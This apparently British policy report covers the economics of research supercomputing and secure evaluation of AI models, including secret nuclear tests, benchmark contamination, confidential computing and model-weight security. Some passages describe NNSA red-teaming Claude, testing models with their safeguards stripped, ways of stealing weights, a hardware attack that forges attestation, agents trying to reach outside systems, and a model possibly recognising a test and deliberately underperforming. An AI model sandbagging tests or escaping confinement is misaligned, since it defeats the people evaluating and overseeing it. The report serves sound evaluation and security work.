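Snapp-Childs and colleagues review several comparisons that divide the market price of a service by what it cost to provide. A 2018 study found that outsourcing a university supercomputer's work would have cost three times as much as running the machine. For the example above, the ratio is 2.3 at Amazon's London price but only 1.3 at October's typical deal price, so the advantage over renting depends heavily on which rental price the analyst uses.

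Another study applied the method to XSEDE, which allocated time on American academic supercomputers and supported their users from 2011 to 2022. NSF would have paid two to three times as much for those services on the open market. This is evidence that XSEDE was efficient, but the comparison assumes that NSF would have wanted to buy everything XSEDE provided.

To judge whether XSEDE was worth having, researchers added up the market value of the discoveries and other products its users created. They then worked out what share of that value would cover XSEDE's cost, and argued that XSEDE deserved credit for at least 1 per cent, which was enough. The 1 per cent figure is a judgement. They could also say that $200 million spent on XSEDE supported $4.5 billion of grants, but much of that research might have gone ahead without it.

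Apon and colleagues found in 2010 that American universities with a computer among the world's 500 fastest published more and won more grants. But rich universities can afford both supercomputers and successful researchers, so the computer may not be the cause. The method is also hard to repeat, because by November 2024 American universities had funded only 15 of the systems on that list with their own money.

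At Purdue University, Smith compared 21 years of computing speed and staff pay with research output. Every extra $100,000 a year for computing support staff was associated with $14.3 million more research spending and ten more doctorates. An extra 100 teraflops (a ten-thousandth of an exaflop) of computing was associated with $1.3 million more research spending and about two more doctorates. A later study of five universities also found that research output was more strongly linked to staff than to machines.

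These results support spending more on people, but they don't show that one employee brings in $14.3 million. Purdue may have hired support staff because its research was growing, and grants may have paid for some of them. Snapp-Childs and colleagues also make an arithmetic error that favours hardware. They say that spending $100,000 on about 200 teraflops is associated with $6.45 million more research spending, but Smith's figures imply $2.6 million. Several of them, including Smith, run or have run such facilities, so they have an interest in the answer.

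National auditors are more independent, but they do not calculate a return either. The National Audit Office found tangible benefits at all six British research facilities it examined, none of which was an AI supercomputer. It also found that UKRI's decision-makers do not rely mainly on cost-benefit estimates, because the benefits of new research facilities are so hard to predict.

Selection bias is the most serious weakness in studies that compare users of public computers with other researchers. Reviewers give computing time to the applicants they consider most promising, who would probably publish more even without it. One analysis suggested that papers produced with XSEDE were cited more than similar papers, but Snapp-Childs and colleagues warn that others cannot easily obtain the data or repeat the analysis.

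A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it. A funder could also draw lots among proposals that reviewers rate equally. Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, so suitable comparison groups should exist. Researchers would need to check whether unsuccessful applicants found computers elsewhere, because that would make the benefit of an award look smaller.

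DSIT's evaluation of AIRR had little time to do this. The contract ended in March 2026, eight months after AIRR's official launch, when many of the projects had yet to publish anything. It was worth £265,000, about 0.1 per cent of the £250 million programme, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website.

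## Why tests for sensitive uses cannot be run in the open

Most evaluations need no secrecy. A researcher can download an open model, test it on published questions using a university cluster and post the scores for anyone to check. Other tests need protection, for largely unrelated reasons. The questions or the model may be secret, for example. The reason determines what a secure setting has to protect, from whom and for how long.

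### Secret questions and dangerous answers

To test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, evaluators must ask it about weapons and know which answers are right. The answer key is often more sensitive than the questions. The internet has many claims about nuclear weapons, some of them false, and anyone who saw an official answer key could learn which are true.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person. A model that wrote out a weapon design on a university computer might therefore leave secret information on a machine not approved to hold it. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

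A useful test measures how much a model adds to what a determined reader can already find. To judge that, testers need to know which steps in building a weapon are still hard, and governments keep that secret. Secrecy around a test may protect very little if a student could produce a paper design in a library 50 years ago, as in the Phillips case, but such a design is a long way from a weapon.

### How the US nuclear agency tested Claude

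Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it began a formal partnership in February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has secret knowledge about nuclear weapons. In April, NNSA experts started "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or attacking it to find its weaknesses, by trying to get information from it that could help someone develop a weapon. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading model in one before. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

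Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the results. Anthropic does not test its model on nuclear topics itself, and NNSA gives it only high-level measures and guidance, so the company knows less than the government about how the model performs on them.

After a year of testing, the partners started building a filter to spot dangerous nuclear conversations. As Anthropic describes it, they worked in five steps:

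1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate questions about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that let Anthropic's staff read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated several hundred artificial prompts of both kinds.
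4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked them against the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the filter and repeated the cycle.

NNSA did not have to explain the secrets behind its list. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic used more than 300 artificial prompts rather than hand over its customers' conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

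The filter caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures also give the make-up of the test:

share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

Only around 80 of the about 300 prompts were harmless, which is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still have a more than 40 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. If a million people discussed nuclear subjects and 100 of them wanted a weapon, such a filter would flag about 95 of the 100, along with 10,000 innocent people.

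The filter raised false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a portion of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reported these cases in August 2025 without giving an error rate for real use. The share of harmful conversations that the filter misses would be especially hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of them.

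The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company.

### Test questions that leak into training data

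Publishing even a harmless test, such as one on school arithmetic, can ruin it. If the web text used to train a model includes the questions and answers, the model may score well by remembering them, a problem researchers call contamination.

Test questions spread quickly online. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that a web crawl from January 2025 already contained 10 per cent of the questions set in early 2024 for AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils. The same crawl contained 5.5 per cent of GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic problems that had been almost absent from older collections of web text.

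*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on how far this can raise scores. The researchers trained three copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first was trained on 15,000 clean examples, which included no test questions. The second was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus the entire contents of six tests, repeated three times, for a total of 13,735 items. The third was trained on 1.2 million clean examples. The table gives the percentage of questions each copy answered correctly at the first attempt. The GPQA figures are calculated from the published averages.

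| Test | 15,000 clean | 10,000 clean plus the tests | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Average | 42.5 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

Training one copy of the model on the test questions raised its average score by 10.8 points, even though that copy had less training of other kinds. It beat the copy trained on 87 times as many examples on GPQA and Minerva, so an agency choosing between the two on GPQA alone would probably pick the weaker model. On AMC 2023, training on the questions made no difference.

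Rewording test questions does not prevent training on them from inflating a model's score. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training on paraphrased GSM8K questions raised Llama 2's score from 28.7 to 95.3. A developer who searched the training text for exact copies of the test questions would not have found the paraphrases.

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) separates memory from ability more cleanly. The researchers first train a clean model on 1,840 general examples and 660 practice problems from GSM8K. They then train it further with 660 of the 1,319 test questions mixed in, and hold out the other 659. This lets them compare how one model performs on questions it has seen and on similar ones it has not. They also repeat the experiment with paraphrased questions that keep the same numbers and answers.

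All these experiments deliberately added test questions to small training sets. Accidental exposure among trillions of words may have much less effect. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta classed 41 per cent of GSM8K as contaminated but estimated that this had added at most 1.3 points to any of its models' scores. It found both heavy contamination and large gains on two other tests, PiQA and HellaSwag. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a check for whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test's questions in their published order than in other orders, which it should not do unless the test file was in its training data. The paper found no evidence of widespread word-for-word contamination in the models it examined, but the check can miss paraphrases.

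A published test can still be useful, but its users can't easily tell how much of a score comes from memory. Keeping the questions private avoids this problem. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, did this with DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry methods with both good and harmful uses. It developed the set with CAISSI and announced it in October 2026. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Across roughly 30 models, accuracy was generally about 50 per cent, and the best model reached 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

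### NIST's tests on hidden data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, now runs hidden tests as a general service. It launched the service, called the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026 and scheduled testing to begin in August.

An organisation with original data that nobody else can access gives NIST the data and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models that work with NIST's standard interface. NIST runs each model on the sequestered test set in order of arrival, as capacity allows, according to its road map, first released on 24 July (NIST, 2026). The data owner learns how leading models perform on its problem, and developers learn how their models compare with rivals' without seeing questions they could train on. NIST publishes each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty.

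The first three tasks each give a model text and images and ask for a written answer. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them as follows:

| Task | Purpose | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | A first step towards automatic tuning of tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes most |
| Human genome variants | Basic checking of genetic differences, to help build reference data for clinical tests | 10,000 | Average error rate |
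| Public safety events | Spotting emergencies in images that people cannot watch continuously | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines missed events and false alarms |

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says that submitted data and models will be protected as "controlled unclassified information", an American category for material that is sensitive but not secret. But the road map lists making the system secure enough for operational data of that kind as a goal for the finished version, so agencies with such data may have to wait until then.

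At launch, NIST had results from only one model. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor score can stay away. NIST also warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data or tasks. It hopes to reach hundreds of tests, which may allow broader conclusions in some cases.

### Unreleased models and missing safeguards

When a chatbot refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do if someone broke its safeguards. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic found that refusals could lower the scores on several biology tests. The company took some of the reported scores from an earlier version with the safeguards removed.

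Anthropic has given CAISI and AISI versions of its models with every level of protection, from none to full, as well as safeguards it had not yet released. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anyone who stole the unprotected version would have no safeguards to defeat, and a competitor would value any unreleased model. A voluntary American framework announced in 2026 allows up to 30 days of government testing before release, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The secure setting therefore has to be ready before the model arrives.

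One objection to testing a model without its safeguards is that removing them may change the model in other ways. The unprotected Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic also suspected that some of the model's faults, such as overstating what a design could achieve, were worse in that version than in the public one. It did not think this changed its conclusions. Testers can reduce the problem by running both versions and stating which produced each score. The need to keep an unprotected version secret doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can remove those safeguards themselves.

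### Patient records and private conversations

A hospital that wants to know whether a model can summarise its notes needs to test it on notes like its own. NIST likewise says that test data in general should reflect the real application. But sending a patient's record to a commercial model discloses it to whoever runs the computer, even if the company never trains on it. The hospital can avoid this by bringing the model into a trusted research environment.

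Artificial patient records would be a simpler way to identify a poor model and might not require a secure environment, but a hospital would still want to confirm a good result on real records before relying on it. Invented patients are likely to be tidier than real ones. The nuclear filter showed a similar gap between artificial and real data. It raised no false alarms on artificial prompts but made mistakes as soon as it was used on real conversations, which Anthropic called "more complex and surprising".

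### The conditions of real use

In February 2026, Claude was the only model on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it worked within the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture for troops. A public test reveals little about how a model will behave there when two sensors disagree or a report is several hours old. A realistic test needs real sensor data, and publishing that data would show an enemy what the sensors can detect. Documents used to test a model on intelligence analysis may likewise reveal their sources.

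One drawback of secrecy is that the organisation that wants to use the model often runs the trial and decides who hears about a bad result. Secrecy also limits the choice of models. The three rivals that Axios named, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were available on the military's unclassified systems, so officials would have struggled to compare them with Claude on classified work. Outside researchers could test all four on invented sensor reports and find many general faults, such as overconfidence when evidence conflicts, but they would miss faults that arise only from the real system's data formats, delays and operators.

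### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test they cannot see. Anthropic has tested several models on whether they can design DNA that escapes the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. By September 2026, it had become increasingly doubtful about the test's scoring, which could reject designs that might work and pass others that would not, and it planned to drop the test. If more independent biologists could have examined the scoring, they might have found the fault sooner, but publishing the scoring method could also have helped someone evade the checks.

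Secrecy also makes results harder to compare over time. In July 2026, Anthropic defined "high concern" on the DNA test as escaping every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, the definition required this for all ten. Readers can see that the threshold changed, but they cannot rescore the old answers to measure the effect.

Even small changes to a test can reverse a ranking. On a virology test, Claude Opus 5 originally scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to matter. But readers know about the reversal only because Anthropic published both sets of scores, and they have no scores for the nuclear tests.

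### Summaries, cleared reviewers and substitute tests

The easiest remedy is to publish a summary. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, describe many tests in enough detail for outsiders to question the reasoning. MCNAIR used these descriptions to review the company's conclusion about chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how transparent and verifiable several companies' cards are. But a summary can leave out the result. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that CAISI had spent a week testing what Claude Opus 4.6 could offer biology experts in a national security context, but did not say what CAISI found.

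Reviewers with security clearance could find errors that no summary reveals by checking the questions, the marking and the raw answers, provided they had not helped design the test. NNSA's experts would not be independent judges of the nuclear filter, because they wrote the list it is based on. Few people have both the clearance and the expertise, and the government that runs the tests also grants the clearances. Reviewers would have more credibility if they could publish a short verdict, including any disagreement, which the agency could review only to remove secrets.

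Testers can privately share material that is dangerous but not classified. AI companies receive the virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so different developers can run the same questions. Human experts averaged 22.1 per cent on the test, compared with 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers without access still have to trust the companies' scores, but rivals could at least repeat the test if a company's result looked odd.

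Open substitutes avoid secrecy by measuring a related but harmless skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a test about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Biologists with doctorates scored 14 per cent on some of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.3 per cent on the test. Anthropic expects a model that does badly on the test to be unable to help with creative weapons work. Anthropic can't say what a high score means, because nobody knows how closely the two skills are related. A substitute is therefore best for deciding which models need the secret test, and it becomes less useful as more models do well on it.

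How long the secrecy must last depends on the reason for it. If testers hide questions only to keep them out of training data, they can publish each set once they have written a replacement, and outsiders can then look for errors in the old results. Secrecy that protects an unreleased model may end within weeks, when the model becomes public. Nuclear questions may have to stay secret for decades, so the most realistic check on those tests is a second team of cleared experts.

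## How secure environments for data, models and tests are built

A test on sensitive material usually involves three parties: the tester, the developer of the model and the operator of the computer. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, describe a similar "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres, where users, model owners and operators all have reasons to distrust one another. In an evaluation, three things need protection:

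| What needs protection | Main threats |
|---|---|
| The tester's questions and data | The developer could train on the questions; the operator could copy patient records |
| The developer's model weights | The tester's staff, the operator, other users or foreign spies could steal them |
| The results | Either side could alter the score; published results could reveal private data |

Operators also have to protect the machine from malicious code, and from agents that try to reach outside systems, as several did in 2026.

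### The Five Safes

Many trusted research environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s for sharing confidential data with researchers. If a team wanted to test how well a model summarises hospital notes, the framework would apply as follows:

- **Safe projects.** A panel confirms that the test is lawful and benefits the public. The team may not use the notes for anything else.
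- **Safe people.** Named researchers complete training and sign an agreement with penalties for misuse.
- **Safe settings.** They work on a remote desktop with no internet access and no way to copy files out.
- **Safe data.** Staff remove names and addresses, and supply only the notes that the test needs.
- **Safe outputs.** Staff check every result before it leaves.

The team also has to bring the model into the closed workspace. This is simple for a model with open weights, but a company may not want to hand over a private one.

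Output checks take skill because someone can combine harmless figures to learn about one person. Suppose a researcher publishes the average age of ten patients at a clinic, 40, and later publishes the average for the same ten and one newcomer, 42. Anyone can then work out the newcomer's age:

(11 × 42) − (10 × 40) = 62

Checkers therefore refuse results about very small groups and compare new results with earlier releases. A model's overall score on the hospital test would pass easily. Examples of its mistakes would be more useful to other researchers, but they would contain parts of patients' notes.

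Removing names from a medical note may not be enough to hide a patient's identity, since the note can also mention a rare disease or an unusual job. According to OpenMined's *Two Years In*, the organization is working with Indiana University on tools that remove identifying details from medical text. Another approach is to give researchers artificial records. OpenMined reported after the NAIRR pilot's first year that Oak Ridge had tried this for cancer reports with resources from NAIRR's secure branch.

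OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026). A researcher typically writes a program using invented records in the same format as the real ones, then sends it to the data owner. The owner inspects the program, runs it on the real records and returns the result. The owner needs staff who can read code well, because a program could hide a patient's details in an innocent-looking number.

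### Patient records on a supercomputer

A few isolated servers are enough for many health studies, but training a model on millions of records may require a supercomputer. There, unrelated users share the network and storage so that the machine can run at full speed. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a malicious user might break out of the software that confines a job, or infer another user's data from clues such as timing or power use, which is called a side-channel attack. An operator can reduce these risks by using separate logins, encrypting each project's storage and thoroughly clearing memory between jobs. But if it reserves chips for one protected project, they may sit idle while other researchers wait.

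Oak Ridge built a system called Citadel to handle protected data on its existing supercomputers. OLCF's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021) says Citadel covers health records, other personal information and data under arms export rules, on Summit, Frontier and other machines. In 2022 a team from Oak Ridge and the Department of Veterans Affairs used Citadel to transfer veterans' health records to Summit and analyse them there, according to insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Lab and Veterans Affairs Use Summit Supercomputer Security Framework* (2022). The project is good evidence that researchers can analyse protected data on one of the world's fastest computers, but weaker evidence that the data is secure, because there is no published account of hostile users trying to break in.

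NAIRR's secure branch relied on the same laboratory. The Department of Energy, which leads the branch with the National Institutes of Health, kept Summit running past its planned closure at the end of 2023 to support the branch. In one of the pilot's first 35 projects, Vanderbilt University and Oak Ridge proposed a new way to protect patient data, according to Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024). Summit closed in November 2024, but Citadel also covers Frontier, so the laboratory can still accept protected data.

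The administrators still control the whole machine, as they do with Isambard-AI. A hospital can accept that under a contract with a public laboratory, but a company lending an unreleased model might not accept it.

### What a classified environment adds

ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, covers walls, alarms, soundproofing and entry. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts these rules for companies' AI data centres. The draft standard requires entrances that stop anyone from following an authorised person inside, and shielding that blocks the faint radio signals computers give off. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. The network would have no connection to the outside world, and any link between two sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would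 not expose the data.

In a government facility, staff also need security clearance, and the system needs accreditation, in which an official reviews the evidence that it is secure and formally accepts the remaining risk. The building and the computer system generally need separate approvals, and a major change can reopen the review. This process suits AI poorly because developers release new models and supporting software every few weeks. On an isolated network, engineers cannot download a missing driver, so they have to inspect each file and carry it in.

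The model itself is easy to carry. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. But the accelerators to run it also have to be inside. An NVIDIA B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 183 gigabytes ≈ 5.5

A single copy therefore needs at least six B200s, and long agent tests need many copies running at once. Agencies cannot lend these chips to outside researchers between tests, so the chips may often be idle. The hypothetical £270 million machine that costs £1.54 per GPU-hour when in use 80 per cent of the time would cost £6.16 at 20 per cent, before spending on guards or shielding.

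The US government has acknowledged that its classified users fall behind the public in access to new AI models. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that new models from several suppliers reach them quickly. Its stated aim was to close the "capability gap" between the public and national security staff.

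Agencies can use cloud companies' services instead of building everything themselves. Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, reported that Amazon had opened a service for contractors' secret work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. A month later, CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to leading AI developers, announced that it would put its platform inside accredited intelligence facilities. Its partner Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle accreditation and security. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, identifies clearance as the main constraint, ahead of chips. If so, spending more on hardware alone would not get new models to classified testers sooner.

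### RAND's five security levels

The research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five levels of security according to the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access records |
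| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Encrypted transfers, weights kept off laptops |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access, several approvals for sensitive actions |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, physical limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

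Each level includes the measures in the levels below it. A gap in one area can undermine the rest. For example, strong encryption is little use if an engineer has left a second copy on an ordinary server.

The limit on outgoing data exploits the difference in size between a model and its answers. If a cable could carry only a million bits a second, copying a terabyte of weights through it would take:

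8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits a second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

The same cable could carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second, assuming four bytes per token, which is more than enough for many tests. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits make training across several sites harder. Thiergart and colleagues would require large data transfers between protected areas to be carried on encrypted drives, which they concede might rule out such training.

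RAND concluded in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force includes security staff from AI companies, want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Buildings and chips take years to design, so their first draft concentrates on work that companies must start early. Nevo proposes a national effort towards the same goal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

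Companies seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to judge which security level their data centres meet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that operators either treat AI facilities like ordinary data centres or make up their own rules. Level 4 has become more practical since 2024, when RAND considered confidential computing unready for everyday use. However, none of this evidence suggests that any AI data centre had reached level 5 by 2026.

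A classified government data centre starts with better premises and vetting than most companies, but RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. Its experts disagreed most about the top two security levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

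### The American plan for high-security data centres

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. It asked NIST to write technical standards with those agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *America’s AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025).

NIST published its first draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, a year later and took comments until 25 September 2026. The draft analyses threats to the computing system and makes basic recommendations. It leaves the building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to other work. These omissions matter because the strongest attackers can exploit weaknesses in any of these areas and a finished building is expensive to change.

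On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 ordered officials to write a plan within 90 days to give national security agencies enough computing. The plan should include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI in national security uses, both subject to congressional funding. A week before that deadline, the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) could cite only the order to write the plan. It found no completed data centres that it could attribute to the 2025 Action Plan.

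The National Nuclear Security Administration has launched its first agency-wide cloud approved for secret nuclear weapons data, which already supports several lines of work. The agency has not published how many people use it or how fast it is, so it is unclear whether the cloud could run large AI evaluations.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Guards and clearances protect a machine from outsiders, but a developer may also want protection from the people who run it. Confidential computing provides this through an enclave, a protected part of the hardware that the operator can switch on or off but cannot look inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check the enclave before trusting it with secrets. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the process for Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators. The order can vary, but it usually works as follows:

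1. The operator starts a program in the enclave. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operator never receives.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of the software would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The processor issues a report containing the fingerprint, with a digital signature that traces back to the manufacturer. The accelerator issues its own signed report to prove that it is genuine and has its protections switched on.
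4. The remote party checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. It also looks for a random number that it sent at the start, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
5. If everything matches, the remote party sends the enclave a key to unlock its data or weights.

Data then travels encrypted between the processor and the accelerators. Commercial services already use parts of this process. Microsoft runs language models in such enclaves and publishes which versions of the model, software and instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The paper proposes a similar system for public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications, so that applicants could verify which model assessed their applications but not inspect it.

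### How much it slows a model

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same eight-chip server with the protections on and off. With tuned software, running a model was about 1 to 3 per cent slower with protection. With standard software, it was often 30 to 40 per cent slower, and training on all eight chips was 10 to 13 per cent slower. A test that normally needs 1,000 GPU-hours would therefore need about 1,030 at a 3 per cent loss of speed, but about 1,670 at a 40 per cent loss.

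Most of the avoidable delay comes from communication, because the chips calculate as fast with protection as without it. Each instruction from the processor to an accelerator takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In one experiment, a program sent 181 separate instructions for every step of the model's work, and each step took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the researchers bundled the instructions, the delay fell to 4 per cent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites earlier measurements of a loss of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

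Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but they explain their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They did not measure models spread over several servers, where the links between servers would need to be encrypted. The protections also disable some tools that engineers use to diagnose slow programs, so a testing agency might struggle to achieve the tuned result by itself.

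### A test in which both sides keep their secrets

Suppose a government has 600 secret questions about weapons, and a developer has an unreleased model with a trillion parameters. The developer won't hand over the weights and the government won't reveal the questions. They could use a server with eight B200s as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a short program that puts each question to the model, marks the answer and reports only the number correct. Experts from both sides read the code and record its fingerprint.
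2. The developer encrypts its weights and the government encrypts its questions and answer key. Each gives the other a fingerprint of its files, so neither can substitute different ones later. The government first adds random data to its file, so that the developer cannot use the fingerprint to test guesses about the questions.
3. The server loads the agreed program into an enclave with no outside network connection except for a narrow channel for keys, attestation reports and the result.
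4. Each side checks the attestation reports. Both then send their keys to the enclave.
5. The program unlocks the files, confirms their fingerprints and runs the test.
6. The enclave signs a result, such as 438 correct out of 600, together with the fingerprints of the program, weights and questions. It then erases the keys and shuts down.

The score is 73 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points because the number of questions is limited. Both sides can verify that the agreed program produced this score from the files they had fixed in advance. If the developer later lets the government check the fingerprint of the model it releases, the government can also confirm that this is the model it tested.

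A single score reveals very little about the questions. It has 601 possible values, so it carries at most about 9 bits of information, compared with 600 bits if the program listed which answers were right. But a developer could learn more by submitting many slightly different models, so the two sides should limit the number of runs.

Reporting only a total score also makes errors in marking hard to find. The government could let cleared experts read the answers, since 600 short answers would reveal little about a model's trillion parameters. The developer would then have to trust those experts with whatever the model wrote. Attestation cannot reveal whether the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, or whether the program has a flaw that both sides missed when they read it.

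### Weaknesses in the hardware

The most serious weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company built a device for under $1,000 that fits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD hardware, which let them forge reports, including ones that made an NVIDIA accelerator appear protected when it was not.

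Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers generally exclude such attacks from their security guarantees. This matters in the worked example because whichever side houses the server could attack it. The developer and the government could use a neutral site with guards from both sides and seal the server in a tamper-evident case. They would then be relying on some of the same physical security that a classified environment provides.

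Both sides also have to trust the chip manufacturers, which vouch for the keys that sign the reports. A foreign government testing an American model might worry that the US government could pressure Intel or NVIDIA. Thiergart and colleagues find other gaps in current accelerators. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the processor's enclave to isolate their memory, so a flaw in the processor could expose the accelerator too. An attacker might also extract weights by combining several permitted operations, none of which would reveal them alone. New chip designs could fix these problems but would take years to develop.

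### OpenMined's trials and its agreement with CAISI

OpenMined has tried to turn these methods into a practical service. Under the Christchurch Call, an international effort against violent extremism online, its software let outside researchers study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion without taking copies of users' data. In 2024 it ran a trial with AISI and Anthropic in which a tester and a developer used an enclave to keep their files secret from each other. The trial used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and public biology questions in place of secret ones.

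The trial showed that three organisations could complete the procedure together. It did not test whether the method works for a leading model, because even the largest version of GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters and runs easily on one chip. The participants also had little to lose from a leak, so they didn't have to decide whether they trusted the hardware with a valuable secret.

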